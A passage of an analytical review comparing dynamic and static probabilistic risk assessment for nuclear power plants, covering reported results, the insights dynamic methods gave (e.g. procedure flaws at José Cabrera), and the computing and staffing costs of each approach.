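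The dynamic model contained two steps that the static tree lacked. If the control room misdiagnoses the leak, two operators go to the flooded area, where the model assumes they always recognise it. If all the sensors fail, the rising water disables another system after about 75 minutes and triggers a further alarm. Berchtold and Eraerds attribute the lower result to these steps and to the long time available for closing the valves. They call the results preliminary.

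The static results show that little of the gap between the two estimates comes from timing. Failure of the control room's diagnosis accounts for 99.6% of the static flooding probability. According to the static model's importance measures, removing that event would lower the result by a factor of 275, to 6.2 × 10⁻⁶, which is within about 25% of the dynamic estimate. Only the histories in which staff close the valves too late to save the pumps need a simulated clock, and they contribute 0.17 × 10⁻⁶, or about 3% of the dynamic total. Whether the lower, dynamic estimate is right depends mainly on whether the operators sent to the area would always find the leak and report it in time.

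This is also the only comparison in which the gap clearly exceeds the stated uncertainty in the static result. The static result's 5th percentile, calculated in RiskSpectrum, was 1.3 × 10⁻⁵, higher than the dynamic estimate. Berchtold and Eraerds had not yet calculated an uncertainty range for the dynamic model.

### When the static model receives the same timing information

In *A Comparative Analysis of Dynamic and Conventional PSA Methods*, Choi and Kim (2025) tested whether a static model could match a dynamic one. They modelled one hour of an accident caused by a 2-inch pipe break. The crew has to start high-pressure water injection and open the atmospheric dump valves, which cool the reactor by releasing steam. The later the crew starts injection, the earlier it must open the valves.

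For the dynamic version, Choi and Kim divided the injection time into blocks of about 10 minutes. They used the thermal-hydraulic code MARS-KS to find the latest safe time for opening the valves in each block. The resulting event tree had 11 sequences. They assumed lognormal distributions for the times of both actions and obtained a conditional core damage probability of 3.688 × 10⁻⁴.

The refined static model kept an ordinary event tree with three sequences but replaced the fixed success criterion for the valves with a curve fitted through the simulated limits, *y* = *a* − *b* ln(*x*), where *x* is the time when injection starts and *y* is the latest safe time for the valves. The core is damaged in the region above the curve, so integrating the joint distribution of the two action times over that region gave the probability used in the tree. This is the same kind of calculation as P(T >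 W) in the previous section, except that the available time for one action now depends on when the crew performed the other. The refined static model gave 3.725 × 10⁻⁴, 1% higher than the dynamic result.

Choi and Kim acknowledge that their dynamic case is an approximation that "essentially models failure modes in discrete divisions" and does not fully capture continuous time. The static model has a continuous boundary, so it treats time more finely in this comparison.

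The values printed in the paper do not reproduce the reported totals. The table below applies Choi and Kim's distributions, assuming they are in minutes, to the limits in their dynamic tree. The median crew starts injection after 29 minutes and opens the valves after 38.

| Injection starts (minutes) | Latest safe valve opening (minutes) | Probability of starting in this block | Probability that the valves open too late | Probability of core damage |
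|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | 49.63 | 0.001 | 0.25 | 0.0002 |
| 10–20 | 32.18 | 0.131 | 0.67 | 0.088 |
| 20–30 | 23.66 | 0.398 | 0.89 | 0.355 |
| 30–40 | 19.21 | 0.292 | 0.96 | 0.281 |
| 40–48 | 18.01 | 0.106 | 0.97 | 0.103 |
| After 48 | none | 0.073 | 1 | 0.073 |
| Total | | 1 | | 0.90 |

These inputs imply that 90% of such breaks end in core damage, about 2,400 times the reported figure. Choi and Kim must have also multiplied by a factor of roughly 4 × 10⁻⁴ that they do not state. This factor could be the probability that automatic injection fails and the crew has to act. It could also be the frequency of the break, in which case the reported figure is a frequency, not a conditional probability.

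The static result has a similar problem. The event tree shows two core damage sequences, at 4.390 × 10⁻⁴ and 3.650 × 10⁻⁵, which add up to 4.755 × 10⁻⁴, not the reported 3.725 × 10⁻⁴. If the sum is correct, the static result is 29% higher than the dynamic one. Choi and Kim also report that the integral over the failure region is 0.626, while the first five rows of the table, which seem to describe the same failure, add up to 0.83. A continuous boundary should give a somewhat lower value than 10-minute blocks, but it is hard to see how 0.626 and 0.83 lead to totals only 1% apart.

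Despite these discrepancies, a static model can come close to a simulation once the analyst knows which two times interact and where the boundary lies, since even a gap of 29% is small compared with the data uncertainty in most PRAs. Choi and Kim say that the static approach needs less computing, but they took its boundary from the same thermal-hydraulic runs. The static approach saves computing only if analysts can find that boundary with fewer runs than a dynamic tree would need.

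### Station blackouts at realistic probabilities

Han, Kim and Kim (2025), of the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute, used a better-controlled design. *Dynamic PSA-based Multi-unit Accident Scenario Modelling Approach* applies a direct simulation program, DynaScen, to a plant that has lost grid power. They first ran the program without any rules about when each component has to start, which should give the same results as the static model. The static and DynaScen totals were both 0.234, and every individual sequence agreed within about 1%. When they switched on the timing rules, the total fell to 0.226, a drop of 3%.

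Some individual sequences changed much more than the total. One rose from 0.0033 to 0.030, a factor of 9.3, while another fell from 0.026 to 0.0025, so most of the second sequence's probability had moved to the first. In this test the program still used the static model's success criteria and ran no thermal-hydraulic calculations, so the changes reflect timing alone. The probabilities were far from realistic. In the same paper, Han and colleagues calculate a core damage probability of about 2 × 10⁻⁵ for a single reactor that has lost the grid.

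Park, Han and colleagues (2026), in *DynaScen Framework for Dynamic PSA*, repeated the comparison for a station blackout with the plant's actual failure probabilities and 100 million sampled histories. They could not run a thermal-hydraulic code that many times, so they used two shortcuts to decide which histories ended in core damage. One was a set of rules based on engineering judgement and past simulations. The other was a deep learning classifier trained on runs of the code MAAP5. The static model gave a conditional core damage probability of 2.75 × 10⁻⁶. The rules gave 2.63 × 10⁻⁶, or 4% less, and the classifier gave 7.22 × 10⁻⁶, or 163% more.

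The two dynamic estimates differ from each other far more than the rule-based one differs from the static result. The classifier's higher figure may be an error. It labelled about 460 more histories as core damage than the rules did, out of 100 million, so mislabelling five safe histories in a million would explain the difference. Park and colleagues warn that the classifier's errors matter most when core damage is this rare. The 4% reduction in the rule-based analysis is also uncertain. About 260 core damage histories carry a random error of around 6%, and DynaScen's own reproduction of the static result was 2.59 × 10⁻⁶, slightly below the rule-based dynamic estimate.

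Park and colleagues also ran 10 million histories with the failure probabilities raised, so that core damage became common enough to study. The static core damage total was 0.733. The dynamic total was 11% lower with the rules (0.656) and 12% lower with the classifier (0.646). They report that the rules reclassified 30% of the static model's core damage histories as safe and 0.41% of its safe histories as core damage. These shares do not match the totals, since removing 30% of 0.733 would leave about 0.51.

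Park and colleagues trace most of the histories that moved from safe to core damage to two differences. DynaScen used higher human error probabilities, which came from empirical data, and it counted the steam-driven pump as failed if backup power did not arrive within 4 hours. An analyst could enter both assumptions in the static model, so a change of assumptions can look like a change of method.

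### Direction and size

The table lists the results, with separate entries where a study analysed several outcomes or used several static baselines. A dash means that the researchers' account does not give the number of simulations.

| Study and accident | Dynamic method | Simulations | Static result | Dynamic result | Dynamic compared with static | Main reason for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
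| Acosta and Siu, tube rupture, steam generator overfills | Dynamic event tree | About 200 scenarios | 5.0 × 10⁻² (Seabrook), 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ (Sequoyah) | 4.3 × 10⁻³ | 12 times lower, 27 times higher | Recovery steps, different scope |
| Acosta and Siu, tube rupture, bleed and feed fails | Dynamic event tree | About 200 scenarios | 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ (Seabrook), 4.2 × 10⁻⁵ (Sequoyah) | 4.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 46 and 88 times lower | Recovery steps, different scope |
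| Lee and colleagues, tube rupture | Dynamic event tree | 30 | 2.261 × 10⁻³ | 1.759 × 10⁻⁴ | 13 times lower | Credit for crew actions, no safety system failures |
| Akmali and colleagues, loss of coolant | Dynamic fault tree | None | 1.23 × 10⁻⁷ per year | 2.0 × 10⁻⁸ per year | 6 times lower | Static figure covers more accidents |
| Karanki and Dang, medium pipe break | Dynamic event tree | — | 3 × 10⁻⁶ per year | 6 × 10⁻⁷ per year | 5 times lower | Limiting scenarios in the static tree |
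| Berchtold and Eraerds, internal flooding | Dynamic event tree with crew model | — | 1.71 × 10⁻³ | 5.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 340 times lower | Extra detection and diagnosis steps |
| Choi and Kim, small pipe break | Event tree with time blocks | — | 3.725 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.688 × 10⁻⁴ | 1% lower | Same timing limits in both |
| Han and colleagues, loss of grid power | Direct simulation | — | 0.234 | 0.226 | 3% lower | Order and timing of failures |
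| Park and colleagues, station blackout, rules | Direct simulation | 100 million | 2.75 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.63 × 10⁻⁶ | 4% lower | Within random error |
| Park and colleagues, station blackout, classifier | Direct simulation | 100 million | 2.75 × 10⁻⁶ | 7.22 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.6 times higher | Possibly classifier errors |

The dynamic estimate is higher in only two cases, when compared with Sequoyah's figure for overfilling and when Park and colleagues used the classifier. Neither is good evidence that the static model understated the risk. The lower estimates have weaknesses too, because many of the dynamic models left out failures that the static ones included. Dynamic estimates also tend to be lower partly because static analysts simplify by choosing pessimistic cases. A more detailed model of the same accident will usually give a lower estimate, whether or not it simulates time.

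The comparisons provide little evidence about the errors that arise when one failure makes another more likely, although these errors could in theory be the largest. The clearest hint comes from Acosta and Siu's model, where the failure of a radiation alarm made the crew slower to recognise the tube rupture and raised the probability that they would stop lowering the pressure too early from 0.003 to 0.033. Neither the Seabrook nor the Sequoyah tree included the alarm. Acosta and Siu also mention partial sequences that were more frequent in the dynamic model than in the conventional ones, and they did not expect a dynamic analysis always to give the lower figure.

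Two other studies do not fit in the table. The next section covers a station blackout comparison from Idaho, which is mainly of interest for what it shows besides the total. Hari Prasad, Prasad and colleagues (2021), in *Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assessment Studies for Advanced Reactor Using RAVEN*, simulated a power failure at an Indian reactor design with only one of its four pairs of passive condensers working. The static tree had classed the failure of the condensers as a "deviation from safety", but the fuel cladding stayed below the 400 °C limit in every run. The researchers did not recalculate a probability.

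### How far to trust the comparisons

Most of these researchers had a stake in the dynamic method. GRS and the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute tested their own programs, Acosta and Siu were demonstrating a new method, and one of Akmali's co-authors works for the company that develops the software they used. Choi and Kim, who wanted to show that a refined static model could give similar results, found a gap of 1%. These interests could have affected the results without anyone manipulating them, because an analyst makes many choices in building either model. At Zion, a single choice of break size or of time intervals changed the result by more than the reported difference between the methods. Researchers who expect a difference may also be less likely to write a paper when they find none.

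The studies also rarely separate the effect of the method from the effect of its assumptions. To measure the effect of simulation alone, researchers would have to give both models the same crew actions, failure modes and probabilities, and change only the treatment of time. Han and colleagues came closest and found a 3% change in the total. Their result covers one accident with artificially high probabilities and keeps the static success criteria, so it leaves out any effect that thermal-hydraulic simulation might have. Karanki and Dang's factor of five includes that effect, but also the effect of grouping many histories into a few limiting ones.

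All the comparisons concern single accidents, but many decisions depend on the risk of a whole plant. Correcting an overstated accident risk can lower the plant's total by no more than that accident's share. If medium pipe breaks made up a tenth of the total, Karanki and Dang's fivefold reduction would lower it by only 8%. The much larger reduction for flooding may matter even less, because Berchtold and Eraerds expect the leak itself to be very rare. None of these studies recalculated the total for a complete plant model.

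## What did dynamic analysis show that the bottom-line number does not?

A PRA also shows which accidents contribute most to the risk, how they unfold and what would prevent them. Siu writes that nuclear PRA specialists value these insights at least as much as the core damage frequency. He finds that some developers of dynamic tools mainly promise better risk estimates and say little about how the tools would improve understanding.

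The total can stay almost the same while the accidents that contribute to it change. In the Korean simulation of a lost grid connection, modelling the timing correctly lowered the total by only 3% but made one sequence nine times as frequent. A crude assumption can also favour the wrong remedy. *PSA Technology Reminders and Challenges Revealed by the Great East Japan Earthquake* (Siu, Compton and colleagues, 2016), which drew lessons from the Fukushima accident for the NRC, gives the example of an analyst who assumes that any flood above a certain height will destroy the core. This makes a higher flood wall look better than it is, because in the model earlier warnings, tighter seals and faster repairs cannot prevent the damage.

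Such an insight justifies a dynamic analysis only if a cheaper analysis would have missed it, and it has practical value only if someone uses it to change a design, procedure or licence.

### 20,000 simulated blackouts

*Dynamic and Classical PRA* (Mandelli, Ma and Smith, 2015) compares the two methods sequence by sequence for a station blackout at a boiling water reactor. Steam-driven pumps can keep the core covered with water while their batteries last. If the pumps fail, the crew can open valves to lower the reactor's pressure and then inject water from the fire-fighting system. These measures give the crew more time to restore power from the grid or a repaired diesel generator.

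The static model had 54 sequences in three linked event trees. A PRA normally calculates only the sequences that end in core damage, but the researchers also needed the safe ones so that they could match every simulation to a sequence. The usual calculation leaves out the probability that a safeguard works, because that probability is normally close to 1. Here it sometimes wasn't, since grid power returns within 30 minutes in only 13.7% of cases. With the software's default settings, the probabilities of the 54 sequences added up to 1.68 instead of 1, and the researchers had to correct them.

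For the dynamic model, they used RAVEN to draw random times for events such as the crew lowering the pressure or fire water becoming available, and RELAP5-3D to simulate 20,000 accidents. They then condensed the 54 static sequences to 18, defined by four questions:

- How many relief valves have stuck open: none, one, or more?
- Do the steam-driven pumps work?
- Does the crew lower the pressure and inject fire water?
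- If not, does power return in time?

A script sorted each simulation into one of the 18 sequences and recorded details such as the highest fuel temperature and the order of events.

Seven of the 18 sequences had no counterpart in the static model. In all seven, fire water or the return of power saves the core after other equipment has failed. The static model's developers had assumed that once the steam-driven pumps fail, the crew has too little time to lower the pressure and connect the fire-water system. For accidents with a stuck valve, they had left out fire water to keep the trees simple.

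Even if these late actions always worked, giving credit for them would lower the combined core damage probability of the static sequences that the simulations covered by less than a fifth. Given a blackout, that probability is about 0.018, and the sequences in which the static model allows no late rescue contribute about 0.003 of it. But if simulations show that a crew can still connect fire water in time, the plant has a reason to train for it.

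Mandelli and colleagues could not include leaks from the recirculation pump seals in their more detailed dynamic simulations, because their model of the seals was numerically unstable. In the static model, such leaks follow about one blackout in ten and account for 0.011 of the total core damage probability of 0.029, or almost 40%.

The researchers used the simulations to study a power uprate, in which a plant runs its reactor at higher power. The fuel then produces more heat after shutdown, so the crew has less time. In the dynamic model, they only had to change the power level in RELAP5-3D, which calculated the new timing, and they left the probability distributions for the uncertain inputs unchanged. In the static model, an analyst would have to recalculate the affected branch probabilities. For the imaginary plant in the first section, that would mean finding how far the uprate shortens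 the 8-hour limit for restoring power, then looking up the probability that the power is still off at the new limit. Mandelli and colleagues acknowledge that this would take only a "few system simulator runs".

They also ask whether the results of the dynamic approach are worth the effort compared with current practice. They conclude that the limitations of event trees and fault trees are not acceptable for the uses their programme has in mind, because static models don't automatically account for a power uprate or ageing. This is an argument for convenience, and perhaps for completeness, since an analyst who recalculates by hand may miss a branch. It doesn't show that 20,000 simulations are worth more than a few.

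No plant is known to have changed anything because of the study. Idaho National Laboratory's *Risk Informed Analysis of Commercial Nuclear Reactors* describes how plants could use the approach under 10 CFR 50.69, an NRC rule that lets them relax some requirements for equipment of low safety significance. The laboratory demonstrated this in a test case involving a large pipe break.

### Success criteria that depend on the size of the leak

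A static PRA usually applies one success criterion to a whole range of accidents. In *Dynamic event trees without success criteria for full spectrum LOCA sequences*, Queral, Gómez-Magán and colleagues (2018) dropped the fixed criteria for loss-of-coolant accidents (LOCAs) of every size at a pressurised water reactor. They used a method developed by Spain's nuclear regulator, the Consejo de Seguridad Nuclear. It generates a dynamic event tree and then, for sequences whose outcome is uncertain, finds the damage domain, which is the set of break sizes and action times that push the fuel past its safety limit. Integrating the probability distributions over that domain gives the frequency of damage. They found that the success criteria vary with break size and that conventional PRA "significantly" overestimates how often damage occurs.

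In *CSN Experience in the Development and Application of a Computer Platform* (2016), Izquierdo Rocha, Hortal Reymundo and colleagues on the regulator's staff report results from an earlier version of the calculation, which simulated breaks from 1 inch to a complete rupture of the pipe. For breaks under 7 inches, the plant needs one of its two high-pressure pumps and one of its two low-pressure pumps. For larger breaks, one low-pressure pump is enough. If the high-pressure pumps fail, the crew has to cool the reactor through the steam generators. The outcome then depends on the size of the break, how long the crew waits, and how many accumulators work. Accumulators are pressurised tanks that empty into the reactor automatically once its pressure has fallen.

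Eight of the 18 sequences in the study's final tree can end either safely or in damage, depending on the break size and the timing. An ordinary event tree has to assign each of them one outcome. The table shows the effect for the four sequences in which the high-pressure pumps fail and the crew starts the cooling. Their combined frequency is 6.0 × 10⁻⁶ per year, and about 8% of that ends in damage.

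| Treatment of the four sequences | Total damage frequency per year |
|---|---|
| All counted as damage | 1.33 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Divided by damage domain | 7.8 × 10⁻⁶ |
| All counted as safe | 7.3 × 10⁻⁶ |

These totals are sums of the individual sequences. The Spanish report gives 8.27 × 10⁻⁶ for the middle row, apparently because it counts the four sequences twice. A pessimistic static analyst would overstate the total by a factor of 1.7, and an optimistic one would understate it by 6%. In all three rows, at least half of the total comes from failures of the low-pressure pumps, which an ordinary fault tree would also identify as the main problem.

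Static PRA can also use more detailed success criteria. Izquierdo Rocha and colleagues note that the PSA for the AP1000, a Westinghouse reactor design, already uses "expanded" event trees similar to theirs. Siu writes that analysts have explored success criteria for operating reactors extensively, and cites the NRC's thermal-hydraulic calculations for the Byron plant, which support the agency's static models. The Spanish regulator's staff present their calculation as an illustration of the method and report no plant changes resulting from it.

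A dynamic analysis of steam generator tube ruptures showed that the usual criterion of core damage can miss serious accidents. It simulated 21 sequences for a reactor with three steam generators. Three ended with overheated fuel. In another six, the fuel never got hotter than 603 K (330 °C), far below the limit of 1,477 K, but the calculated thyroid dose to someone near the plant was 3.6 to 4.6 times the limit. A Level 1 PSA that considers only core damage would count all six as safe. A static analysis could also include a dose criterion, so the insight comes mainly from considering the dose. The simulations identified which crew actions affect the dose, especially stopping the emergency injection in time.

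The Indian study in the previous section gave a similar insight. Hari Prasad and colleagues found that the fuel cladding took about 2.4 hours on average to reach its highest temperature, and concluded that the crew would have ample time to act and relatively little stress. They call this valuable input for the design but report no design change. Their runs varied four physical quantities, such as the heat transfer coefficient, but not the timing of failures or crew actions, so an ordinary uncertainty analysis would have given the same result. Siu also advises reviewers to ask whether a problem might develop too slowly to prompt the crew to act at all.

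### Recovery with portable equipment

After Fukushima, plants around the world bought portable pumps and generators and wrote procedures for using them. A static tree can represent this equipment as one more safeguard that works or fails. But its value depends on how long the crew takes to fetch and connect it, what else they are doing, and how much time they have.

*Quantitative risk reduction by means of recovery strategies* (París, Queral and colleagues, 2019) applies the Spanish method to an accident in which a pressurised water reactor loses all the water supply to its steam generators. They chose this accident because the crew may try to restore the normal supply and connect portable equipment at the same time, and they wanted to calculate how much each strategy reduces the risk. Siu considers the approach useful because it lets the plant's condition determine the time available to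 the crew. But he points out that the time each action takes follows the same fixed distribution regardless of how the accident develops, and that the model does not represent the crew's reasons for choosing an action.

The 1985 accident at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio shows why operators' reasons for their decisions matter. The plant lost all feedwater, and the operators' procedures called for feed-and-bleed cooling, which releases radioactive water into the containment building. According to Siu, they decided against it, partly to avoid the contamination and partly because they thought they could restore the normal water supply in time, which they did. A model with fixed action times would treat their decision as a delay or a failure.

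Siu and colleagues describe how vehicles carrying mobile power supplies began to arrive at Fukushima about six hours after the blackout started. Workers did not finish the first connection, to one system in unit 2, until the following afternoon. Minutes later, the hydrogen explosion in the unit 1 building damaged the equipment. A model with a fixed time for connecting a generator would not capture how an accident at one reactor can undo work at another.

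Siu thinks a simple dynamic model would also help plants prepare for storms. Hurricane Andrew reached the Turkey Point plant in Florida two hours earlier than expected, and high winds began an hour before the second of its two reactors had reached the planned stage of shutdown. The model would need only the time and staff each task requires, with no reactor physics. As far as he knows, at least one plant hit by a storm had to make such choices during the event without a systematic analysis beforehand.

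París and colleagues studied a measure that plants had already adopted, so the decision to buy the equipment did not depend on their work. Conventional PRA can also estimate the measure's benefit. The NRC included portable equipment and a new type of pump seal when it re-evaluated its full PRA of a reference plant, and found that both reduce the risk to the public. Dynamic analysis would be more useful for deciding how many people to assign to the task and when they should start, which a single success probability cannot show.

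### Switching off a working safeguard

An error of omission is a crew's failure to do something necessary, and an error of commission is a harmful action. The three best-known reactor accidents all involved errors of commission. At Three Mile Island, the operators cut back the pumps that were adding water to the reactor. At Chernobyl, they disabled a signal that would have shut the reactor down automatically. At Fukushima Dai-ichi unit 1, they closed off the isolation condenser, a passive cooling system. Siu says none of these actions was random, because training and circumstances shaped each decision.

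Harmful crew actions are hard to include in a static tree because the analyst has to think of them first, and there are far more of them than the tree has room for. A simulated crew can take such actions after misreading the plant's condition, which is why Siu sees dynamic PRA as a way to account for them.

Dynamic PRA's ability to reveal how safety systems might be deliberately disabled is so far mostly unproven. Five years after Fukushima, Siu and colleagues listed this kind of error as an open challenge for PSA, including for new reactors that depend on passive cooling. Siu later wrote of dynamic PRA's "potential" to solve the problem, but did not cite a plant where it had revealed a previously unknown error of this kind.

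A Spanish study comes closest, although the written procedure requires the harmful action. Izquierdo Rocha and colleagues describe simulations of a small pipe break in which the high-pressure injection pumps are unavailable at first. Under the Westinghouse emergency procedures, the crew keeps the reactor coolant pumps running to push the remaining water through the core. When high-pressure injection returns, the crew should switch the coolant pumps off.

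For a 3-inch break, the result depends on when injection returns and the crew switches off the pumps:

- Before about 900 seconds, the core still holds enough water, and the injection keeps the fuel cool.
- Between 900 and 1,200 seconds, the water level is too low for injection alone, and the pressure is still too high for the accumulators to empty. The fuel cladding exceeds its temperature limit.
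- After 1,200 seconds, the pressure is low enough for the accumulators to refill the core.

The researchers varied the break size and recovery time in a thermal-hydraulic code and found that leaving one of the three coolant pumps running kept the cladding below the limit in every case tested. They did not need to calculate a probability to reach this result. They proposed two improvements to the procedures but do not report that any plant adopted them.

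### Would a good analyst have found it anyway?

Sceptics can say that a trained analyst could have reached most of these insights with a few extra simulator runs. Mandelli and colleagues concede this for the power uprate. Siu agrees that conventional analysis is sometimes more efficient and may even be more insightful. He compares conventional analysts to skilled slide rule users and dynamic analysts to skilled Excel users. The slide rule user may have a better sense of whether an answer is the right size.

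The coolant pump study is a partial reply, because a few extra runs help only if the analyst chooses the right ones. Most analysts would expect an action to become steadily safer or steadily more dangerous with delay. Someone who simulated switching off the pumps at 10 minutes and at 25 minutes would have found both safe and might reasonably have stopped there. A dynamic analysis that samples many switch-off times is more likely to find the dangerous five-minute window in between.

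Sceptics also reply that detail does not guarantee realism, and Siu, though a supporter, gives the same warning. Poorly known inputs need wide probability distributions, which can produce values that the physical model cannot handle. Some parts of a simulation may also be more realistic than others. In his 1993 tube-rupture simulation, the simple plant model sometimes disagreed with the procedures that the simulated crew was following, because the real procedures came from better plant models. An apparent insight from such a simulation could come from this mismatch.

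There is less evidence about designs than about procedures. Siu mentions a few advanced reactor projects that apparently used dynamic PRA, including early design work on ASTRID, a French sodium-cooled reactor, but he describes no resulting design changes.

The clearest case of a change comes from the Spanish regulator's first application of its method, at the José Cabrera plant. This reactor had only one steam generator, so after a tube rupture the crew could not isolate the damaged generator and cool the reactor with another. The regulator's staff simulated the accident with an operator who followed the emergency procedure mechanically, and let the program branch into different sequences. In some of them, the simulated operator kept repeating the same steps and never got the pressure low enough to connect the system that removes heat after shutdown. The staff then repeated the analysis with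 a more complete plant model and found that some sequences did not match those in the utility's PSA. The regulator took licensing action to resolve the differences and required several changes to the emergency procedures.

Simulating the procedure and the plant together through many branches exposed the flaw, and the regulator could require the changes regardless of the core damage frequency. This account comes from the tool's developers, and a careful engineer might have found the loop by stepping through the procedure beside a simulator. But the utility had submitted an analysis that did not match the simulation, so the advantage was more than theoretical.

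## What does dynamic analysis cost, and when does it repay the cost?

The cost of a dynamic PRA depends mostly on how much of the plant's physics and crew behaviour it simulates. One engineer can build a model of diesels, batteries and repair teams, but a model that runs a thermal-hydraulic code thousands of times can take a university group years of work. Developers tend to report how many simulations they ran, but not the hours worked or the money spent. Siu gives no figures either. The evidence on cost therefore consists mainly of run counts, computing times for small test problems, and the price of the static models that plants already have.

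### What a coupled simulation needs

In a coupled model, the thermal-hydraulic code's results depend on which pumps and valves are working, and whether they work can depend on the pressures and temperatures the code has just calculated. Analysts therefore have to link the code to a model of the equipment and its controls so that the two exchange these values at every time step. They also need a program that creates the branches or draws the random values, and often a model of the crew.

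A team led by Ohio State University used five programs to simulate a station blackout and a loss-of-coolant accident at generic pressurised water reactors, according to the project summary, *Integrating static PRA information with risk informed safety margin characterization*. The team ran 9,587 scenarios with RELAP5-3D, about half as many as in the Idaho blackout study, to see which damaged the core, and another 4,610 with MELCOR to see which would expose a person at the site boundary to more than 10 rem of radiation. The work produced two doctorates, three journal papers and five conference papers. The summary doesn't report hours or budget, but two doctorates represent several years of work, and a full PRA covers many more than two initiating events.

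The simulations also need input data. The Ohio State team used nine branching conditions for the blackout and 21 for the loss-of-coolant accident. The blackout conditions included the time to restore mains power and the time and size of a leak from the coolant pumps. Each condition with a variable time or size needs a probability distribution, whereas a static tree may need only one number. Siu notes that some of these inputs have sparse data, others describe actions that plant staff have never had to perform, and a few, such as how an operator interprets an alarm, are not directly observable.

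Inputs can also depend on each other. In Siu's example, the heat transfer coefficient and the friction factor both depend on the properties of the same fluid. If the program draws them independently, it can simulate a physically impossible plant. With 21 conditions there are 210 pairs to check for such links, and with nine there are 36. On the other hand, a simulation can make more use of data such as incident records, which often show when a crew noticed a problem and what it tried first. A static model reduces much of this to a success or a failure.

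Computing time is the easiest cost to measure. If each of the 14,197 Ohio State runs took two hours on one processor (an assumption, not a figure from the project), together they would need about 28,000 processor hours. That is more than three years on a single processor but only twelve days on a hundred. But the number of possible runs grows quickly with the number of conditions. Nine conditions with two outcomes each give 512 combinations, and 21 give about 2 million, before counting differences in timing.

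In *A Benchmark of Dynamic Reliability Methods for Probabilistic Safety Assessment*, Pan, Di Maio and Zio measured computing time on a much smaller problem, a water tank with two pumps and a valve. A control system is meant to keep the water between 6 and 8 metres deep, and the system fails if the tank overflows or runs dry. They simulated 30 hours of operation with a dynamic event tree, with direct simulation, and with a hybrid that builds many event trees with randomly drawn branching times. The table shows their results for components that do not age.

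| Method | Time step | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic event tree | 40 minutes | 4.4 hours |
| Hybrid, 100,000 trees | 6 minutes | 2.5 days |
| Direct simulation, 300,000 histories | 6 minutes | 7.6 days |

The event tree was fastest partly because of its coarser time step. Its computing time grows exponentially with the length of the simulated period, while that of the other two methods grows roughly in proportion. The hybrid found rare failures much faster than direct simulation, taking about half an hour of computing for each case in which the tank ran dry, compared with about five hours.

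After a week of computing, Pan and colleagues obtained a modest correction to the static results. The static calculation, a sum over six minimal cut sets, gave an overflow probability of 0.0110 and a dry-out probability of 0.00023. The counts from the direct simulation imply about 0.0088 and 0.00012. The static probabilities are higher because the calculation treats the system as failed as soon as the components fail, although the water takes hours to reach the limit. Over 500 hours that delay hardly matters, and the static overflow probability of 0.408 is within about 2% of the simulated one.

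Researchers have found several ways to reduce the computation. In their chemical reactor study, Karanki and colleagues found that dynamic event trees gave results fairly close to those of a direct simulation with significantly less computation. Nielsen (2014), in *Branch-and-Bound Algorithm Applied to Dynamic Event Trees and Uncertainty Quantification*, cut the computation for two station blackout analyses by more than 60% by deleting branches that could not lead to fuel cladding failure. This works only if the deletion rules are right, and Nielsen based them partly on expert judgement. For the pressurised water reactor, he also found that a simple physical model gave adequate results because the plant had enough redundant equipment.

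Idaho National Laboratory suggests replacing the slow code with a fast approximation trained on its results, or using a detailed code only for the parts of an accident that need it. Such approximations can introduce their own errors, as the trained classifier in the Korean blackout study may have.

Ranking the components adds to the computing. To rank a component, an analyst compares the core damage frequency with its value if the component has failed and its value if the component never fails. A static model can recalculate these values quickly because it only has to re-evaluate its cut sets. The Idaho researchers note that an analyst with a dynamic model must either repeat the whole analysis for each case or estimate the answers from the runs already made. Repeating the analysis for *n* components takes 2*n* + 1 analyses, so ranking 50 components with 20,000 simulations per analysis would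 take about 2 million simulations.

Analysts then have to interpret the output. Reading all 14,197 Ohio State histories at ten minutes each would take about 2,400 hours, more than a working year. The team instead used a statistical method to group similar histories. Siu warns that grouping can hide a rare, severe accident among frequent mild ones unless the analyst chooses criteria that separate them.

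The work also needs people who understand reactor physics, operator behaviour, statistics and software, and Siu lists training and keeping such people among the unsolved problems. This shortage may ease, since engineering students increasingly learn simulation while many experts in event trees and fault trees are retiring. Siu also thinks developers have to move from research to making a product, with written requirements and formal testing.

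### The static model a plant already owns

*PRA Cost Summary*, an undated attachment on the NRC's website, gives cost ranges for static PRAs of American plants. It doesn't name the currency, which is presumably US dollars. The table shows the ranges in millions, with totals added.

| Type of PRA | Development | Peer review | Resolving review findings | Upkeep per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal events | 0.60–4.00 | 0.09–0.15 | 0.08–0.25 | 0.13–0.15 |
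| Fire | 1.50–4.00 | 0.35–0.63 | 0.13–0.50 | 0.05–0.25 |
| Earthquake | 1.50–3.50 | 0.15–0.25 | 0.20–0.25 | 0.10–0.15 |
| Total | 3.60–11.50 | 0.59–1.03 | 0.41–1.00 | 0.28–0.55 |

A plant with all three has therefore spent about 4.6 to 13.5 million on building and reviewing its models, and spends several hundred thousand a year keeping them current. For internal events, plants at the upper end of the range substantially rebuilt their models and spent almost seven times as much as plants at the lower end, which upgraded an existing model. This difference gives some idea of what starting again costs.

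Siu thinks the success of static PRA may be the greatest obstacle for developers of dynamic tools. A plant cannot recover the money it has already spent on static models, so that spending alone is no reason to keep them. But an existing static model can often answer the next question for little more than the cost of an analyst's time, while a dynamic model requires a new project. Unless the dynamic model fully replaces the static one, the plant also has to pay to maintain both. Even for established methods, cost is partly an open question. One aim of the NRC's Level 3 PRA project was to evaluate the "realistic cost" of building new Level 3 PRAs.

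### A dynamic model without a physics code

The 1986 model of power recovery at Three Mile Island Unit 1 avoided most of these costs. T. J. McIntyre and Siu built it in SIMSCRIPT II.5, a language for discrete event simulation. The program keeps a list of future events, such as "battery A is empty" or "the grid returns", and jumps from one to the next without calculating anything in between, so each history needs only a few steps. When a diesel fails, the program adds to the list the times when its battery will run out and when the repair will finish. Whichever event comes first decides what happens next.

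The model mostly used the same failure and repair times as a static analysis. McIntyre and Siu judged that the plant had enough staff to repair the diesels and restore the grid connection at the same time, but the model could also represent a shortage of staff. Siu does not report how many hours the analysis took.

For the imaginary plant in the loss-of-power example, the static tree counts the 8-hour limit for restoring power from the loss of the grid, whereas a simple dynamic model counts it from when the last diesel stops. If outage lengths follow a lognormal distribution that matches the static tree's two recovery probabilities, and the shared fault disables both diesels at the start, the dynamic model lowers the estimated core damage frequency from 5.9 × 10⁻⁶ to about 2.9 × 10⁻⁶ per year.

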